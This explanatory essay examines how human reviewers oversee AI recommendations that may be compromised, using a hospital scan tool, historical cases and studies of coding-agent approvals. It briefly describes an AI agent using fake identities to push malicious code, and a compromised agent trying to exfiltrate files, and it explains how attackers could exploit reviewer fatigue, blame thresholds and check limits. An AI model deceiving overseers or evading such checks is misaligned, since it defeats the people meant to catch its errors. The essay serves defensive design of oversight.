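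The screen leaves out the tool's confidence score, since a compromised tool could use it to discourage a second look. When the radiologist and the tool disagree, she has to give a reason whether she keeps her answer or adopts the tool's, so that switching takes no less effort than keeping her answer. "Something looks wrong, but I can't say what" should count as a reason. The second reading in step 4 follows Agudo and colleagues' suggestion that a third party resolve disagreements between people and AI.

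Reading every scan before seeing the draft reduces the time the tool saves. A hospital that can't do this for every scan could use the full sequence for a random share of them, as long as the tool doesn't influence which ones are chosen.

Gaube and colleagues list logs of AI outputs and clinicians' responses among the technologies that support oversight, but warn that logging can be incomplete. In this design, the record of what the screen showed would help an investigator detect a corrupted display. Keeping the first answer separate from the final one lets the hospital count how often radiologists abandoned a correct answer because the tool disagreed.

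## Checking a recommendation against evidence the AI did not supply

The redesigned screen makes the radiologist read the scan before she sees the tool's answer, but she and the tool still read the same scan. If an attacker has erased the blood from the archived image, her own judgement will be wrong. She needs *independent evidence*, which is information about a case that does not pass through the AI system or share its data sources. The best-known examples of people having or lacking such evidence come from a missile-warning bunker and a uranium plant. Neither used AI in the modern sense, but people at both had to decide whether to believe a computer.

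### A false missile warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow that received data from Oko, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning's reliability as "highest". Petrov told headquarters that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that sunlight reflected off high clouds had set off a satellite's infrared sensors.

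In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for doubting the warning. He expected an American first strike to be massive, so five missiles made no sense to him. He also found the warning suspiciously clear. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he said it had passed 28 or 29 checks, which he doubted was possible under the circumstances. Finally, ground radar showed nothing, and a separate group of operators told him they had registered no launch. Protocol still required him to go by the computer.

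The lack of missiles on radar was almost no evidence against the satellite warning when Petrov made his decision. This was despite radar seeming like an ideal independent check, since it used different equipment in different places to look for the same missiles. According to Forden and colleagues, radar could give Soviet leaders up to 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were supposed to extend this to perhaps 30. Real missiles would therefore have appeared on radar roughly 15 minutes after the satellites reported them. Petrov decided well before that. In an interview quoted in PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), he said it took him two minutes. A note in the 2001 reprint of the Forden article, *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, says less than five, and Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) says ten at most. On any of these accounts, radar would probably have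 shown no missiles by then even during a real attack.

A lack of confirmation counts as evidence only once the confirmation is due. Petrov later put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. Suppose that radar would have detected 95% of real attacks within 20 minutes. If it had detected nothing by then, the chance of an attack would fall from 50% to about 5%. After only five minutes, the chance would still be 50%, because radar could not yet have detected an attack.

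The operators' reports could have been more useful, but the accounts of them conflict. A study by the think tank Chatham House reports that poor weather prevented visual confirmation. The PIR Center article, which is sceptical of the whole story, notes that Petrov said in some interviews that he was forbidden to use the operators' information and in others that it helped him decide. Chatham House also reports that he checked other Oko satellites and that their readings matched the warning. This is hard to reconcile with Forden and colleagues, who describe the satellites as taking turns to watch the missile fields. If he did check them, several readings from the same system agreed on a false warning.

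Petrov's best evidence was probably his existing idea of what a first strike would look like. It didn't come from the satellites, so a fault in them couldn't change it. This kind of knowledge offers less protection against an attacker, who could study what operators expect and show them hundreds of missiles instead of five.

Luck and temperament also played a large part. According to Chatham House, Petrov was covering for a sick colleague that night and had spent several weeks debugging the main computer. He told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues "were taught to give and obey orders". He thought anyone else on the shift would have raised the alarm. Yet in a 2004 interview carried by the Sun Journal, he said he had been "not even close to 100 percent" sure that the warning was false.

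It is also doubtful that Petrov prevented a war, as Pavel Podvig, who co-wrote the Forden article, argues in Korducki (2025), *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*. Alerts went up the chain of command automatically, and Podvig says the leadership would have launched missiles only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. According to the PIR Center, the main warning centre also checked each alert against other warning systems.

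If they are right, what protected the Soviet Union was mostly a procedure that required other evidence, regardless of who was on duty. Such a procedure is a better model for a hospital or a bank than Petrov's intuition. The research organisation RAND describes the same principle in American and Russian missile warning, where operators look for signs of a launch on satellite and radar at the same time. Forden and colleagues add that the Soviet Union apparently gained a second satellite view of the missile fields the following year, from an angle so different that sunlight could not blind both at once.

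### Normal readings at Natanz

Petrov had an alarm to question, but operators at Iran's Natanz plant had normal readings while malicious software called Stuxnet damaged the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reported that Stuxnet was part of an American programme that began under President Bush.

The software could not hide broken centrifuges, so the operators could still see them, but breakage was normal at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* cites officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency who put ordinary failures as high as 10% a year. At that rate, a hall of 1,000 centrifuges would lose about eight a month without any attack. A few extra failures would have looked like bad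 luck or poor manufacturing, especially when the instruments showed nothing unusual. The institute found that between November 2009 and late January 2010, a major problem in one part of the plant directly affected at least 11 cascades, the groups of linked centrifuges that enrich uranium.

The broken machines were independent evidence that something was wrong, but they did not show the cause. Because the readings were normal, the fault seemed to lie with the machines or the people who ran them rather than with the control system. Some analysts think this confusion was the purpose of the attack, because Iran had plenty of spare centrifuges and could have recovered from open sabotage within months. Ralph Langner, a security specialist who analysed Stuxnet, finds it plausible that the attack was partly psychological warfare. Most of the public evidence comes from people involved in the attack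 and from outside analysts, so it is less certain what the operators believed.

The radiologist whose tool hides bleeding is in a position more like that of the Natanz operators than Petrov's. An alarm prompted Petrov to act, and he could ask why nobody else saw the missiles. A normal reading prompts no such question, so the Natanz operators would have needed to routinely compare the control-room readings with measurements taken at the machines, even on days when nothing seemed wrong.

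### What makes evidence independent

Evidence can be independent of an AI system in its source, its path and the people able to alter it. The source is whatever produced the information, such as a scanner, a witness or a pressure sensor. The path is every system the information passes through before it reaches the reviewer. The people able to alter it include anyone with access to those systems, whether or not they are supposed to use that access.

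Evidence often fails as an independent check because it shares a path with the data the AI used. A radiologist who opens the archived scan on a different computer still sees the same image. Evidence can also fail because the same person is able to alter both it and the AI's data, even when the sources and paths look separate. If the hospital's scanner and its archive accept the same administrator password, someone who steals the password can change both.

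The archived scan can expose the tool's error only if the attacker did not alter the archive. The radiologist can't be sure of that, so she should choose evidence that has as little in common as possible with the tool's input. Links on the review screen rarely meet that standard, because the system controls where they lead.

Independent evidence can be useful even if it is less accurate than the AI. An emergency doctor who examines a patient will miss some brain bleeds that would be obvious on a genuine scan, but an attacker on the hospital's network can't change how the patient speaks or moves. If the patient is getting drowsier and one arm is weak, the doctor has reason to recheck a scan that shows no bleed. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County had independent evidence when the tool gave them a wrong score, because they had heard the call themselves.

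### A scan, a payment and a pressure gauge

The table applies this test to three recommendations. In the first, the tool rates a head scan as clear. In the second, an AI used by a bank's client recommends paying a supplier whose bank details recently changed. In the third, an AI at a chemical plant recommends keeping a vessel in service because its pressure is normal.

| Decision | Looks independent but isn't | Practical check | What could still defeat the check |
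|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | The archived image on another screen | Open the original image on the scanner and compare it with the archived copy | The attacker has also reached the scanner, or it has already deleted the original |
| Payment | A call to the number on the invoice | Call the supplier on a number already known from an earlier contract | Someone has altered the stored contract, or an employee of the supplier is part of the fraud |
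| Plant sensor | A display beside the vessel that repeats the same sensor's signal | Read a mechanical gauge fitted to the vessel | The gauge is badly calibrated, or a blockage affects both instruments |

Whether these checks work depends on small details. The clerk who calls the supplier should ask them to read out their account number, because a busy person may agree to a number read to them. The plant operator should write down the gauge reading before looking at the screen, for the same reason that the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the draft. The plant also has to decide in advance how large a difference between the gauge and the screen is acceptable, because otherwise an operator who finds a 4% gap can always blame the gauge.

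Each check tests only one thing. If the scanner's original matches the archived copy, nobody has altered the image between the scanner and the archive. The tool could have misread it, so the radiologist still has to read the scan. If the supplier confirms the account number, the money will go to the right account, but the invoice could still be for goods that never arrived.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

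Organisations often respond to doubt by adding another reviewer, a safeguard that also appears in EU law. The benefit shrinks when both reviewers miss the same errors, and a short formula shows how quickly.

Suppose each reviewer misses a share *m* of the AI's wrong recommendations. Let *r* be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if one reviewer's miss says nothing about the other's and 1 if they always miss the same errors. The share that both miss is:

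m² + r m(1 − m)

The first term is the share of cases that both reviewers would miss if their misses were unrelated. If each reviewer scores 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, each score has an average of m and a variance of m(1 − m). The second term, r m(1 − m), is therefore the covariance of the two scores, which is the extra overlap that comes from missing the same cases.

If each reviewer misses 30% of errors, the formula gives these results:

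| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Extra errors caught by the second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

The extra share caught is (1 − r)m(1 − m), so a correlation of 0.5 halves the benefit of the second reviewer.

Two reviewers can have correlated misses even if they never speak to each other, because the same cases are hard for both. In the earlier example, radiologists caught an average of 40% of errors, which could mean 70% of errors on obvious bleeds and 10% on subtle ones. If there are equally many of each, two radiologists working separately would both miss 9% of the obvious errors and 81% of the subtle ones, or 45% overall. If their misses were unrelated, they would both miss 36%. The correlation of about 0.38 comes entirely from the mix of cases.

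If the archived scan may be false, having the second radiologist view the original at the scanner would help much more than asking for another opinion on the archived copy.

The number of people who support a decision can also mislead if nobody knows where their support comes from. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a software maintainer who rejected an AI agent's malicious code even though the agent had used fake identities to press for approval.

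### Whether a second AI is different enough

Language models often make the same mistakes, even though a second AI from another company seems more independent than a second person who has seen the first AI's draft. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

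On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture made more similar errors. More accurate models did too, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection between them, gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time when both were wrong.

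The 60% figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It doesn't measure how often both are wrong, so it isn't a value of r for the formula above. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers always match. To find r for a pair of scan-reading tools, a hospital would need to run both on the same scans with known answers and count the errors they share.

Kim and colleagues also had one model grade another's answers, which is similar to using a second AI as a reviewer. The grading model gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. In another test, they simulated employers who each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. With 20 employers, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had chosen independently at random, the figure would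 have been about 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of that gap arises because weak applicants should do badly everywhere and some employers would have drawn the same model, but applicants still had far fewer than 20 independent chances.

These experiments measured ordinary errors, but a second AI may be more useful against a deliberate attack on the first. If someone has tampered with the hospital's model, another company's model will probably not have the same alteration, and a sudden rise in disagreements between them could reveal the attack. That benefit disappears if both models read the same altered scan. It also weakens if both are language models that read the same document, since instructions hidden in it might mislead both. A hospital that adds a second model should therefore connect it directly to the scanner instead of the archive.

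### Choosing which cases to check

Independent checks take time, and a hospital cannot send someone to the scanner for every report. A check is worth its cost if:

chance of a harmful error × chance that the check reveals it × harm avoided > cost of the check

Suppose, to put invented numbers on the payments example, that a call to the supplier costs £8 in staff time, that such calls reveal 90% of frauds, and that one change of bank details in 2,000 is fraudulent. The call is worth making if the payment is above about £17,800 (£8 divided by 0.00045, the chance that a call reveals a fraud). If the company suspects that someone has compromised its payment system and the share of fraudulent changes might be one in 100, the threshold falls to about £890. A company could set both thresholds in advance, so that staff don't have to debate during an incident whether a call is worth making.

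The chance of a harmful error is the hardest number to estimate. The AI's own confidence is a poor guide to it if the AI may be compromised, so the rule should use facts from elsewhere, such as the size of the payment, whether the bank details are new and whether the company could get the money back. An attacker who learns the threshold can stay below it by splitting one payment into several. The company can make this harder by counting the total paid to a new account over a month and by calling about a random sample of smaller payments.

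Random checks are much more likely to detect corruption when reviewers have independent evidence. In the previous section, rereading a random 5% of scans gave radiologists only a 22% chance of catching any of the 50 corrupted cases. Suppose the attack altered the archived scans, and comparing each sampled scan with the scanner's original reveals 95% of the alterations. With the same 5% sample, the chance of finding at least one corrupted case rises to about 91% (1 − 0.9525⁵⁰).

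Software could make that comparison for every scan and alert a person only when the images differ, as long as it runs outside the archive and the AI system. But harmless differences would cause false alarms. If compression or a software update changed one image in 100, a sample of 500 scans would produce about five false alarms alongside two or three real alterations. Staff who had investigated a few false alarms might begin to dismiss the rest, as pilots did after false terrain warnings.

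Some decisions can't wait for a check. A company can hold a payment for an hour while a clerk reaches the supplier, usually with little harm. A patient with a possible bleed may not have an hour, so the emergency team should treat a suspicious case as urgent while a radiographer compares the images. The hospital should find out beforehand how long each check takes, because a result that arrives after the decision can't help the patient, just as the radar data came too late to help Petrov decide.

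## Authority, time and working controls for overriding

A reviewer with good evidence that a recommendation is wrong may still be unable to stop it from being followed. A radiologist who has seen a bleed on the scanner's original image needs permission to reject the draft report, enough time to do it, and a control that changes what happens to the patient. A hospital can take away any of these without altering the AI.

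### Two air-defence systems with similar controls

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the two systems because their controls are nearly the same but the two services use them differently.

Crews of either system can identify each radar track themselves or let the computer do it. In a semi-automatic mode, the computer picks out the threats and a person decides whether to fire. In the fully automatic mode, the computer fires at anything that meets set criteria unless a person stops it.

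| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrine | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default, since ballistic missiles leave very little time to decide | Prefers the crew's decisions, with several qualified sailors helping to identify a track |
| Training | Critics said it relied on rote drills at the expense of judgement | A 1991 manual warns that identification equipment may be faulty and puts the responsibility on the crew |
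| Worst known errors | Shot down two coalition aircraft in 2003, killing three people | Shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing nearly 300 people |

In some of the 2003 Patriot incidents described earlier, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track. The crews had the authority to refuse, at least on paper, but they had learned from doctrine, drills and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War to react quickly and trust the system. Kahn and colleagues quote a researcher who concluded that a semi-automatic system with badly trained staff is "de facto a fully automated system".

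A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found a chain of human and technical failures behind the losses, including faults in Patriot's displays and software. So training and doctrine were only part of the cause. (A third friendly-fire incident that year was a different kind of mistake, because a Patriot battery was the target.)

The Navy's approach has its own risks, because a crew that is free to disagree with the computer may do so wrongly. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes reported that an approaching aircraft was military and descending. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft that was climbing. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend.

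The Army's habits seem to have lowered the catch rate, while the Vincennes crew made a false override. A few disasters in two organisations can't show which approach is safer overall, especially since the systems did different jobs and nobody has published a count of each crew's correct decisions. They do show that a "reject" button gives people little real authority if their training and orders have taught them not to use it.

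Doctrine also determines what happens when the reviewer runs out of time. Under the Navy's 1991 manual, crews were to send aircraft to look at a contact that did not answer an electronic request to identify itself. If time was short and the contact still had not answered correctly, they had to assume it was an enemy. A hospital likewise needs a rule for when the emergency department calls and the radiologist is still unsure. If the rule is to accept the AI's draft, an attacker can get it through just by keeping her unsure.

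### Who takes the blame

Managers can remove a reviewer's authority without changing any rule. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a TechDispatch report from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU institutions' privacy regulator, describes how this happened in Polish job centres. Between 2014 and 2019, the centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could officially override its choice, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited this because they feared scrutiny from above. The advisers also had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to override.

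The EDPS lists several mistaken assumptions about human oversight, including the belief that reviewers have the authority to decide. Reviewers may let a recommendation stand because they fear the consequences of overriding one that turns out to be right. They may also put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. TechDispatch cites an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending tended to do this, and were no more likely to follow fair AI recommendations than unfair ones.

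A short calculation shows how blame changes a reviewer's decision. Let *p* be the chance, in the reviewer's opinion, that the recommendation is wrong. Let *A* be the blame for accepting a wrong recommendation and *O* the blame for overriding a correct one. A reviewer who only wanted to avoid blame would override when pA is greater than (1 − p)O, which means:

p > O / (A + O)

If wrongly accepting a recommendation and wrongly overriding it bring equal blame, a radiologist trying to avoid blame will override once she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If a wrong override brings four times as much blame, she will wait until she is 80% sure. The patient needs a much lower threshold. If a missed bleed is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, she should override a draft that reports no bleed when she thinks there is more than about a 9% chance (1/11) that it is wrong. These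 numbers are invented, but they show how much blame can help an attacker, who would have to keep her doubt below 80% instead of below 9%.

After a disaster, blame can shift to the person who accepted the recommendation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In her 2019 paper, quoted in The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, Elish argues that a person in a complex automated system may similarly absorb the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails, which protects the technology at the operator's expense.

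The radiologist can therefore face both kinds of blame at different times. On an ordinary day, only her overrides draw attention, so she learns to agree with the AI. If the attack later becomes public, she can be blamed for having agreed, because her name is on the report.

Threatening to punish people who accept wrong recommendations would raise *A*, but it would also encourage them to override correct ones to protect themselves. Lowering *O* is safer. The hospital could state in writing that a radiologist may reject a draft without anyone's permission. It could also judge a mistaken override by what the radiologist knew at the time. Allegheny County call workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a mandatory case, which may be one reason they were worse at correcting scores that were too high, although the data can't show this.

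TechDispatch recommends looking beyond the individual after a failure. If a controller misses a critical alert, investigators should ask why the system produced more alerts than anyone could manage. In the hospital case, they would ask how many reports the radiologist had to sign that night.

### Minutes per case

The time available for each case is easy to estimate:

minutes per case = number of reviewers × minutes each has for review / number of cases

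Suppose the hospital has three radiologists who can each spend six hours a day reading head scans, and 180 scans arrive daily. That allows six minutes per scan, which is enough if a normal reading takes five. But when a radiologist disagrees with the tool, she has to look again, write a reason and perhaps compare the archived image with the scanner's original, which might add eight minutes.

The number of disagreements depends on how well the tool is working. With radiologists who are right about 88% of scans on their own, the formula from the earlier section gives these figures:

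| Tool's accuracy | Scans with a disagreement | Average minutes needed per scan | Daily shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 15.8% | 6.3 | 48 minutes |
| 70% | 34.8% | 7.8 | 5 hours 21 minutes |

The department is slightly short of time even when the tool works well, and it needs almost another full-time radiologist when the tool deteriorates. Without one, the quickest way for radiologists to clear the queue is to stop disagreeing with the tool. A hospital that staffs for a normal day will therefore lack time for review when the tool is compromised. It could keep a radiologist on call for such days or decide beforehand which scans can wait.

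Targets can also leave staff too little time for review. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and sent debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to TechDispatch, many processed them without proper review because internal policies and targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

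The most detailed recent figures on workload come from AI coding agents, which write software and ask permission before certain actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) gives an illustrative count from inside OpenAI, where 720 of 10,000 coding-agent actions would have had to wait for a person under manual approval. Reviewing those requests at 30 seconds each would take six hours. Many are mundane, such as fetching a web page.

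Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. That number alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are probably safe. If one request in 100 were dangerous, people who rejected 3% could be catching every dangerous one or none. An audit cited by TechDispatch found that Spanish police followed an algorithm's assessment of domestic violence risk in 95% of cases, and that rate alone doesn't prove carelessness either.

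In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An organisation estimating how well its staff would resist an attack should use the late-session figure, because an attacker may be able to time the attack for then.

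An automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. People caught only six that it missed, so adding their judgement would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to support its decision to make automatic review the default. The testers might have been more careful if their own code had been at risk, or less careful if nobody had been evaluating them. In a separate test by the safety company Apollo Research, the automatic reviewer missed 7% of synthetic attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

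Reviewers' habits also seem to change over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between people's first and latest reviews. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which may reflect a growing backlog. Better code could explain some of the extra approvals, and Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. However, approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

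More time per request would help only if people could tell what they were approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. A person who approves a routine-looking request to run an installation script also approves whatever the script contains.

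Anthropic's users rejected 39% of the agent's plans but 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans give people more reasons to object, including matters of taste, so the difference doesn't prove that people read them more carefully, but it does suggest that people still push back when they're asked about something they understand. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone, and that irreversible actions could require extra confirmation. Reviewers could then spend most of their time on the few requests where a mistake would be permanent.

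Some experienced users have already moved from approving each action to watching the agent as it works. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users turn on automatic approval more often than newer users, but also interrupt the agent more often. This may be a sensible use of limited attention if they notice a harmful action before it finishes.

### The Boeing 737 MAX and an override that did not last

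Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, pilots struggled against flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down to prevent a stall. The crashes show in unusual detail what happens when people can override an automatic system only for a moment, although MCAS was not an AI adviser and nobody had attacked it.

MCAS acted on a single sensor that measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. On Lion Air Flight 610, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high, as Indonesia's transport safety committee explained in its 2019 final report. MCAS responded as if the aircraft were close to a stall and pushed the nose down. The captain used switches on the control column to bring the nose back up, and MCAS stopped. MCAS could start again five seconds after he released the switches, because the sensor still showed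 the same false angle, and this cycle happened more than 20 times.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft the day before with the same fault. They used two cutout switches to disconnect the motor MCAS was controlling, and landed safely. The switches worked because they did not depend on what the software or its sensor reported.

The pilots of the second aircraft, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also used the cutout switches. But these switches disconnected the pilots' own electric control along with MCAS, leaving only a hand-turned wheel. Ethiopia's 2019 preliminary report records that the crew could not work the wheel while the aircraft was flying very fast. The flight data suggest that they then restored the electric power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

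An override therefore has to meet three requirements:

- It takes effect, so the action that the reviewer rejected stops or changes.
- It lasts until a person decides otherwise, even if the system keeps receiving the same false data.
- It does not depend on the system being overridden, including that system's sensors, software and display.

The column switches met the first requirement but failed the other two, because whether MCAS started again depended on its own sensor. The cutout switches met all three, but they made the pilots' job so much harder that one crew apparently reversed them. A control is hard to keep using when it also takes away the tools people need to do the job themselves.

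Boeing had also expected too much of the pilots. Kahn and colleagues report that the US National Transportation Safety Board found the crews did not respond as Boeing's safety assessment had assumed. The Board noted in its 2019 report that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to unintended MCAS commands without simulating the sensor fault that could cause them. The test pilots therefore never faced the stall warning and conflicting speed and altitude alerts that came with the fault. A hospital would make a similar mistake if it tested its override button on a quiet afternoon with one obviously wrong report.

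After the hospital radiologist changes "no bleeding" to "haemorrhage", the tool might reprocess the archived scan overnight and restore its own answer. The software should therefore lock her correction until another person changes it. She also needs a way to reach the ward that doesn't pass through the tool, such as a phone call. Someone can check that the correction has lasted by opening the patient's record an hour later on a system that the tool can't write to.

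AI agents make it harder to say what an override covers. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, one practitioner described refusing several permission requests, after which the agent continued with another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the boundary they had tried to set. Trying another approach is often useful. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's agent finds an acceptable solution after more than half of its automatic reviewer's refusals. But if a compromised agent is trying to send confidential files to an outsider, refusing one method is not enough. The reviewer must also be able to forbid the purpose, and software that the agent cannot change must enforce that limit.

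### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act makes some of these requirements law for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14(4) requires providers to supply such systems in a way that enables the people overseeing them to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the person must be able to do | What could still go wrong in the hospital |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The radiologist knows how well the tool worked when the hospital bought it, but not how well it works now |
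| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows about the bias and still has six minutes per scan |
| Interpret the output correctly | An attacker has changed the output on her screen |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Her manager discourages overrides, or the tool restores its answer |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | The stop control runs through the compromised software |

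Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case. A hospital could argue that a radiologist with 30 seconds per scan has the authority to override, and a regulator or court would have to decide whether she also has the necessary support.

Article 14(5) is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Nobody may act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The second check adds little protection if both people compare the face with the same falsified photograph.

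Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to corrupted training data, corrupted pre-trained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. Under the article, backup or fail-safe plans can also contribute to robustness. These duties concern the AI system, so they would not necessarily protect a radiologist's separate phone line or the scanner's original images. Ditz and colleagues' argument that oversight itself needs protection applies to this gap.

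Most organisations don't yet have to comply with these articles. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as deciding on public benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, which would probably include the hospital's tool. The Act does not cover military systems such as Patriot.

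### Whether a flawed review is worth keeping

Ben Green makes the best-known case against laws of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, and that requiring human oversight makes matters worse by giving agencies an excuse to use faulty or controversial algorithms. The agency can say that a person makes the final decision, and that person can take the blame when the algorithm fails.

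Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then be able to review and approve the proposal before the agency goes ahead. TechDispatch similarly rejects the assumption that human oversight can make up for a system's shortcomings, and says that unlawful systems should be prohibited rather than left for reviewers to correct.

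The evidence in earlier sections supports much but not all of Green's first argument. The Allegheny call workers, who had other evidence and the freedom to use it, corrected many scores that were too low. This suggests that oversight can work under conditions that many policies don't require. His second argument is harder to answer, because even a good reviewer could give a bad system more credibility than it deserves. Approval before deployment also can't protect against an attack that begins afterward.

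Defenders of human review can reply that it has value even when it catches few errors. A named official who must give reasons creates a record that a court can examine, and someone who has lost a benefit has a decision to challenge. TechDispatch recommends clear appeal mechanisms and cites Johann Laux's proposal to let people challenge in court the institutions responsible for oversight. This argument holds only if the appeal goes to someone who can change the result and can see evidence beyond the AI's output, since otherwise the appeal repeats the original error.

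England's 2020 exam grades show how an appeal to outside evidence can succeed where official oversight fails. An algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change its use. But students could compare the algorithm's grade with their teacher's, and after public protests the government went back to the teachers' grades.

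The people who set the conditions for the review must also be held accountable. If a hospital gives a radiologist six minutes per scan and a correction button that doesn't work, holding her responsible blames her for a failure she had little power to prevent, which Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The record should show her caseload, what was on her screen and whether her correction reached the ward, so that an investigator can also question the managers and the supplier.

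Appeals are also much better at exposing some errors than others. A person wrongly refused a benefit usually finds out within days and has a reason to complain, but a patient wrongly told that her scan is clear has no reason to appeal until she becomes seriously ill.

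## Testing reviewers and watching override records for signs of compromise

A hospital that gives its radiologists the authority and time to override an AI still has to find out whether they would catch a wrong recommendation. Their override rate doesn't show this, because a low rate could mean that the AI is usually right or that the radiologists have stopped checking.

Suppose two hospitals each record 20 overrides in 1,000 scans. At both, the radiologists overrode 18 of the tool's errors and two correct drafts. The tool made 20 errors at the first hospital and 100 at the second, so the catch rate is 90% at the first and 18% at the second, even though both have an override rate of 2%. The first sends out four wrong reports and the second sends out 84, including the two correct drafts overridden at each.

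A high override rate is also hard to interpret. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) studied pop-up warnings in the Mayo Clinic's medical records. Staff overrode 99% of the alerts that asked them to verify a patient's home medications. The alert appeared whenever physicians opened the list before pharmacists had finished their part of the work, so the high rate was not good evidence of carelessness. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed research on how often clinicians overrode medication alerts and whether they were right to do so.

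To measure the catch rate, a hospital needs some cases where it already knows that the recommendation is wrong.

### False threats in real luggage

Airports have used *seeded cases* for years. In threat image projection, software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. If the screener reports it, the software tells them it was a test. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that screeners at one European airport detected 88% of these images. EU rules require screeners at many airports to retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their detection rate falls below a minimum.

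The hospital could run a similar test using an old scan that contains a confirmed bleed. It would give the scan an invented patient's name, attach a draft that reports no bleeding, and put it in the queue. This test is harder than the airport's because the radiologist has to find the bleed and disagree with the tool.

### Why people miss rare errors

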